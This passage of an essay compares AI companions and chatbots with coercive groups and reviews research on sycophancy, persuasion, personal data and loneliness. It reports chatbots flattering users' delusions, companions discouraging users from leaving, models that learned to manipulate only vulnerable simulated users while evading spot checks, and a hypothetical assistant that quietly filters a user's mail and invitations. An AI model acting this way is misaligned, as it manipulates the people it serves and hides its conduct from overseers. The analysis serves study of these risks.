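The goodbye experiment used the same lines for everyone, relying on curiosity and good manners, which most people share. Agreement, by contrast, has to fit what the user has just written. Brooks was told that he had made a breakthrough in mathematics, but the same message would mean nothing to a user who thought she was a prophet.

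But fitting a reply to a message takes much less knowledge than predicting a person. Brooks supplied the theory, and ChatGPT had only to praise and extend it. Similarly, in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely, by their measure, to do the same within its next three messages. It did not have to foresee the user's interest, because the user had already expressed it. The test in *DelusionEval* also suggests this, since the newer chatbots had never dealt with these users and had only the text of earlier conversations.

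In a 2025 article, the psychiatric and AI researchers Dohnány and colleagues describe how this could become a loop. A chatbot agrees with a suspicion, the user states it more confidently, and the chatbot adapts to the more confident version. In the averaging model, a coercive group with a doctrine pulls every newcomer towards the same point, while a chatbot that always expresses a slightly stronger version of the user's own view strengthens whichever idea she starts with. Suppose the chatbot's view is always 0.1 stronger than hers, on the scale from 0 to 1. If she keeps a weight of 0.9 on her current view and listens to nobody else, each exchange moves her by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and she goes from 0.2 to 0.9 in 70 exchanges.

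Now suppose she also listens to a friend who thinks the idea is nonsense and always says 0. If the friend gets a share *f* of the weight she gives to others, her view settles where the two influences balance:

*x* = 0.1 · (1 − *f*) / *f*

If half of that weight goes to the friend, she settles at 0.1, lower than where she began. If a fifth does, she settles at 0.4, and if a tenth does, at 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why outside ties might matter so much here. A friend who has a large enough share of her attention can offset the chatbot's influence without having a better argument.

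A loop of this kind can change a person's beliefs a great deal without steering the person toward any particular belief. Someone who wanted users to adopt a chosen belief could not rely on the companion's agreement alone, because most users would never bring that belief up.

Companions also record what users tell them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was touched when her companion brought up a small detail she had mentioned days earlier, and another said hers grew more endearing as it learned about her. Remembering a detail and mentioning it later is more like keeping a file than predicting what someone will do, but it may still deepen the relationship, since most people like to be remembered. The systems also make crude mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues report that when a man told his Replika companion that his wife was cheating on him, it responded by asking for his name.

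Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, found signs of broader adaptation. On each platform, the pattern of replies differed with users' existing psychological risks and with their bond to the companion. They call these comparisons exploratory. A transcript cannot show whether the systems infer what kind of person is writing, or whether anxious people only write different messages and therefore get different answers.

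Users also steer their companions. Members of the Reddit forum advise one another to correct a companion whenever its tone drifts and to praise it when the tone is right. Some save a description of its style so they can restore it after an update. These users monitor their companions and adjust what they can, much as the cadres did with Mr. Hu.

### Reported benefits

Many people say that companions have made their lives better. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a clear net benefit in 25.4 per cent of the posts they analysed and net harm in 3.0 per cent. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12.2 per cent and better mental health in 6.2 per cent. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that she found conversation exhausting because she was always looking for hidden insults. Talking to her companion was restful and left her with more energy to talk to her human friends. Her companion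 seems to have supported her relationships with people, although other members may have used theirs to avoid people.

A young woman in Nguyen and colleagues' sample repeatedly talked to her companion about her family, said that this brought her relief, and told it that she would always love it. The companion also encouraged her to find human support, but when it suggested a therapist, she replied that she could not afford one. Taking the companion away would not have given her a therapist, and she may have relied on it because she had few alternatives.

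Reports of benefits and reports of harms share a weakness, because both come from people who chose to speak. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge this selection in their sample. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large panel of experts, describes the evidence on companions as mixed. As in new religious movements, some people may stay simply because they feel better.

### Differences from a coercive group

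A user can leave a companion by closing an app. Unlike many members of a closed commune, she keeps her home, job and friends. She loses the relationship, which for some people is a serious loss. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell messages made her doubt the decision. Knox and colleagues point out that such relationships have no natural end, and quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. In the threshold model, losing the relationship is usually the only component of the exit cost.

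Users often suffer this loss without wanting to leave. About 17 per cent of the Reddit posts concerned coping with changes to a model or the loss of a companion, and one member described the week without access to GPT-4o as crushing. Unlike members whom a group shuns for disobeying, these users lost a companion because a company updated its software. The updates do not seem to be a means of control, but their effects show how much power a company would have over such users if it wanted to make demands.

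A companion is also only one source of opinion. Asch's participants mostly stopped giving in to the group once they had one ally, and a chatbot user will normally hear other views from colleagues or relatives. Someone who talks to hardly anyone else may hear no disagreement. Users can find sympathetic peers in forums, but those peers don't work for the company. The forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied requires members to write nearly all of each post themselves and bans discussion of whether AI is conscious. Its members therefore support one another's relationships without having to agree on what the companions are.

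A companion has two advantages over a group. It is available at any hour, and it can keep a record of everything the user has told it. The organisers at Barrytown lost five guests who had slipped out at night and compared their doubts. A companion could have talked each of them through those doubts individually that night, but it could not have stopped them from going outside and meeting.

Few laws deal with dependence directly. New York requires companion services to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human, and California requires similar reminders for children, with a suggestion to take a break. Brooks knew throughout that he was talking to a machine, so he would have learned nothing new from a reminder. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that come closer to addressing the behaviour researchers have observed.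 They would forbid companies to design companions to replace social contact, and would require a service to stop promptly when the user asks to leave.

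## Experiments with AI: tailoring to the person against other means of influence

AI companions keep a record of what users tell them, but researchers cannot tell from transcripts how much influence this record gives the companions. They can measure it by giving an AI facts about some of the people it talks to, chosen at random, and withholding such facts about the rest. They can then compare the gain in influence with the gain from other methods, such as giving everyone more information.

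### Political arguments with and without personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared tailoring with other means of influence in three studies of 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. The models argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the average condition, a conversation moved their ratings 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

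The researchers gave the model personal data about a random share of participants. In the first study, this was each person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. In later studies, the researchers added nine more facts, including age, education, party and how much the person cared about the issue, and trained some models to use them. Across all methods, personal data added 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point.

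Most of the other changes they examined made a larger difference.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model facts about the person | 0.43 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| The same, with open models that had little other training | 2.32 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
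| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The models were less persuasive when told to begin by drawing out the person's views, or to appeal to the person's moral values, than when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Both strategies depend more on understanding the listener than listing facts does. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the number of claims seems to have mattered more than whether they were false.

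A file on the person therefore added little to a conversation. A model without the file could still learn about people from what they wrote and answer their objections, which may be partly why conversations worked better than fixed messages. The second model in the table also based its choices on the conversation so far, having learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies tended to change minds. With open models it added only about one claim per conversation, which at 0.3 points a claim would explain about a seventh of its gain. Perhaps it also picked replies that suited what the person had just said, or that were better written for any reader.

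A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The participants had gone back to their ordinary lives after a single short conversation, so some changes of opinion evidently last without a controlled environment.

### Debates in which personal data helped

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit from tailoring. In the experiment, 900 people held ten-minute debates on American political and social questions, such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

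When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with its side were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a human who did not have them. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by an estimated 22 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Having the facts did not make human debaters detectably more persuasive. About three-quarters of the people who faced GPT-4 realised that it was an AI, so its success did not depend on passing for a person.

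The 81 per cent figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating an AI instead of a human. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 isolates the effect of tailoring, and shows that giving GPT-4 personal data raised the odds by about 49 per cent. This estimate is based on 150 debates of each kind and is only just statistically significant (P = 0.04). Small experiments often reach significance only when chance has inflated the effect, so the true gain is probably smaller.

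The format of the debates may also have favoured tailoring. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, whereas the most persuasive conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies contained about 22 checkable claims. Suppose each argument for a policy has a one-in-five chance of appealing to a given person. A debater with room for only one argument gains a great deal from knowing which to choose, but one who can make ten has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one that appeals, without knowing anything about the listener.

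Participants in the debates also had to defend a randomly assigned side. They tended to become more convinced of that side in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had information about them. Tailoring may have worked partly by preventing this shift, which was less likely among people discussing their own views.

The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) took Salvi and colleagues' result to mean that personal data was crucial to GPT-4's success. More recent results are mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three political experiments in which personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy, but this advantage disappeared in a fourth, which included people who received answers without personalisation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but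 not in another. Appeals written for a different sort of person did worse than generic ones, so tailoring can make an appeal less effective if the persuader misjudges the recipient.

Results also depend on what researchers measure. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) warns that people's ratings of how persuasive something is may not match how much it changes their attitudes. This caution applies to some of the evidence for tailoring. In 2024 research summarised in *Tailored to you* (2026), Matz and colleagues matched messages to people's psychological profiles. Recipients rated the matched messages as more persuasive, but the messages also affected how much they were willing to pay or donate. A personality profile might therefore be more useful to a persuader than age and party, as *Personalized to Persuade* suggests.

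The models in these experiments are also old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has since become more persuasive than expert humans. A better model might use the same personal data more effectively, though it would presumably also write better generic arguments.

### Assistants that lean the same way for everyone

A company could also influence people by giving all its users an assistant with the same slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey, and most of them did not notice its slant. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later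 tested biased autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the suggestions, even when people were warned about the bias.

The suggestions did not have to suit each writer, because writers could take some and ignore others. Writing may also have helped to persuade them, since someone who finishes a sentence an assistant began may come to regard the argument as their own, as Lifton thought prisoners did with their confessions.

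A chatbot can favor one side without anyone intending it to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024), 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with chatbots. The Democratic candidate's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, although the researchers had not told the chatbots to support anyone. *I understand your perspective* (2026) notes that voters in a 2024 study of this kind also wanted more such conversations.

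Larger shifts are possible when people know almost nothing about the subject. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, published in 2022, Robert Epstein and colleagues had 1,138 American voters ask a simulated voice assistant about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. One biased answer shifted voting preferences by more than 40 per cent, and several answers with the same bias shifted them by more than 65 per cent. These percentages describe growth in a candidate's support, so a rise from 50 supporters to 70 counts as 40 per cent. When the researchers disguised the bias by mixing in answers that favoured the other side, hardly anyone noticed and the shifts were still large. Few voters would change their preferences so easily about a candidate they had followed for years.

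AI can also imitate a group. For *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, keeping the content of the conversation the same. People who faced several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. Asch had to recruit human confederates to create this pressure. A company can add another agent to a conversation at almost no cost, though it would find it much harder to separate the user from human allies.

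The writing and voice-assistant experiments are good evidence that a uniform slant can change opinions without a model of each user. However, they measured opinions immediately after people used the assistant, so they do not show how long the change lasts. They also did not compare the uniform slant with one tailored to each user, so tailoring might have added to the effect.

### Trials lasting weeks

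*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

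People who used the chatbot more each day also ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. Participants chose how long to chat, so this correlation doesn't show whether longer use made people lonelier or lonelier people chatted for longer. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all made people lonelier. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, the wider project also surveyed 4,076 users about their feelings towards ChatGPT. Comparing heavy users with others in that survey cannot separate cause from effect either.

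*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI. More intensive use went with higher well-being overall, but people who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use it for companionship, so their lives may have been harder before they started using the app.

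Randomized trials of AI companions have produced mixed results on loneliness. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which companions reduced momentary loneliness over a day and a week. In a trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, nearly 300 new university students spent two weeks texting a fellow student they did not know, chatting with a supportive AI companion or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became measurably less lonely, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). These findings are compatible, since a pleasant conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without changing how lonely they feel in general.

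In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. A simple comparison of two groups this size reliably detects only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a smaller effect.

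Averages can also hide effects on particular people. Chen and Hiniker cite *Love, Actually?* (2026), a randomised experiment by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues on AI companions and real-life romantic relationships. Chen and Hiniker summarise it as finding that a relationship with a companion took time and energy away from relationships with people, but only for some populations. The experiment is stronger evidence of displacement than a chat log.

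Chatbots may also change how people experience human company. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 participants in total. Sycophantic chatbots immediately gave people the kind of emotional support they usually get from other people, while human interaction came to seem like more effort. If that continued for years, people might see less of their friends without any message telling them to.

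Even an assistant that people use mainly for work may have some of this effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, and blocked more than thirty of them on participants' browsers. Half of the participants, chosen at random, gave up the assistants for two weeks, and the rest for one day. About 84 per cent of participants said they most often used them for productivity.

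Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. In-person interactions rose by 0.18 standard deviations more in that group. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8 per cent said they turned to friends, relatives or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have asked an AI, though 42 per cent noticed little or no change. Two weeks after the experiment, the group that had abstained for longer was still less lonely.

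The effects are small. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break to do them good, and only 442 answered the final survey. The experiment also had existing users stop, so its results may not show what happens when new users start. Still, it is the most direct evidence here that an assistant can reduce people's contact with each other without manipulating them or trying to be their friend. For example, if a colleague no longer has to explain a spreadsheet, the conversation about the weekend that would have followed may not happen either.

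None of these trials tested whether a chatbot that knew its users well would displace more human contact. *Tailored to you* describes an earlier study that varied personalisation separately from relationship-seeking, meaning how far the AI behaved as though it wanted a bond with the user. Relationship-seeking had some effect on attachment. Personalisation had no detectable effect on how much people enjoyed the AI or on their social and emotional health.

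### When it pays to single people out

The best evidence that an AI can benefit from telling users apart comes from a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and some of the models learned to get those ratings by manipulating users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations might therefore see almost nothing wrong. Extra safety training and filtering the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

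This seems to conflict with the small benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found, but the incentives were different. Suppose a manipulative reply gains 10 extra points with a vulnerable user and loses 1 point with anyone else. Among 1,000 users, 20 of whom are vulnerable, sending it to everyone would gain 200 points and lose 980, a net loss of 780. Now suppose the model picks up a cue that identifies 18 of the vulnerable users along with 49 others. Sending the reply only to these 67 people would gain 180 points and lose 49, a net gain of 131.

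If flattery instead gains 1 point from each of 800 users and loses 1 point with each of the other 200, flattering everyone gains 600 points, and knowing exactly who likes it would raise this only to 800. Identifying people matters most when a tactic works very well on a few and puts off the rest, and much less when most people respond in the same direction, as they generally did to political facts.

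A real case of training on user feedback resembles the second example more closely. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. So many users noticed the flattery that OpenAI reversed the update within days, which would have been less likely if only 2 per cent of them had been flattered.

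*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that models became more emotionally accommodating when given information about a user. The role they were playing determined whether they also became less independent in their judgements. These findings show that models adapt to users, but not that the adaptation changes what users believe.

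A system can also pick out vulnerable users without a model of each individual. It only needs to recognise that someone belongs to a susceptible group, as with the arguments that Chinese interrogators used on priests. But with enough users and feedback, it could learn to recognise ever smaller groups, until in practice this might not differ much from knowing the individual.

### An assistant that handles mail, news and calendar

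Most of these experiments changed one thing for minutes or weeks. Participants kept their friends, read whatever else they liked and chose how to spend the rest of the day. An assistant that sorts someone's mail, summarises the news and manages their calendar could affect all three channels of their milieu at once, for years.

Suppose a woman called Ruth has such an assistant. It puts a message from her sister in a folder of things that can wait, leaves a critical report out of the morning's news summary and offers an old friend a lunch date five weeks away. Each choice would be reasonable on a busy day, and none requires a false statement. Ruth could find the message if she looked, but she uses the assistant so that she doesn't have to. Similarly, most of the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment had ways to read foreign news but saw no reason to bother.

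A short experiment could easily miss the long-term result. In an invented example, Ruth receives two invitations a week and accepts half of them, or 52 a year. If her assistant's filtering makes her miss a fifth of those she would have accepted, she accepts 42 in the first year. If her friends then invite her less, in proportion to how often they saw her the year before, she accepts about 33 in the second year and 27 in the third, though real friends might call to ask what was wrong. In a two-week trial, she would accept an average of 1.6 invitations instead of 2.

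The assistant could do all this without modelling each person, by applying the same rule to every user's personal mail. It could also monitor the results, because it would see which messages Ruth answered and which friends stopped writing. But it would have far more data about each user than the few survey answers that Hackenburg and Salvi gave their models. In Vande Kerckhove and colleagues' guessing games, individual estimates needed more than five observations of a person to be useful, and an assistant would make thousands. The finding that personal data adds little may therefore not apply to the assistant.

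The evidence here does not show that any company's assistant filters people's lives in this way on purpose. An assistant cannot avoid influencing its user altogether, because even sorting mail means putting some of it last. Researchers could study the effects safely by asking volunteers to use an assistant for six months that might favour something harmless, such as local events over national ones. In one group, the assistant would apply the same rule to everyone. In a second, it would use each volunteer's full history to decide what to show and when, and in a third it would have no slant. Researchers could compare the first two groups to measure how much knowing the individual adds to an AI's influence when it controls a large part of a person's surroundings.
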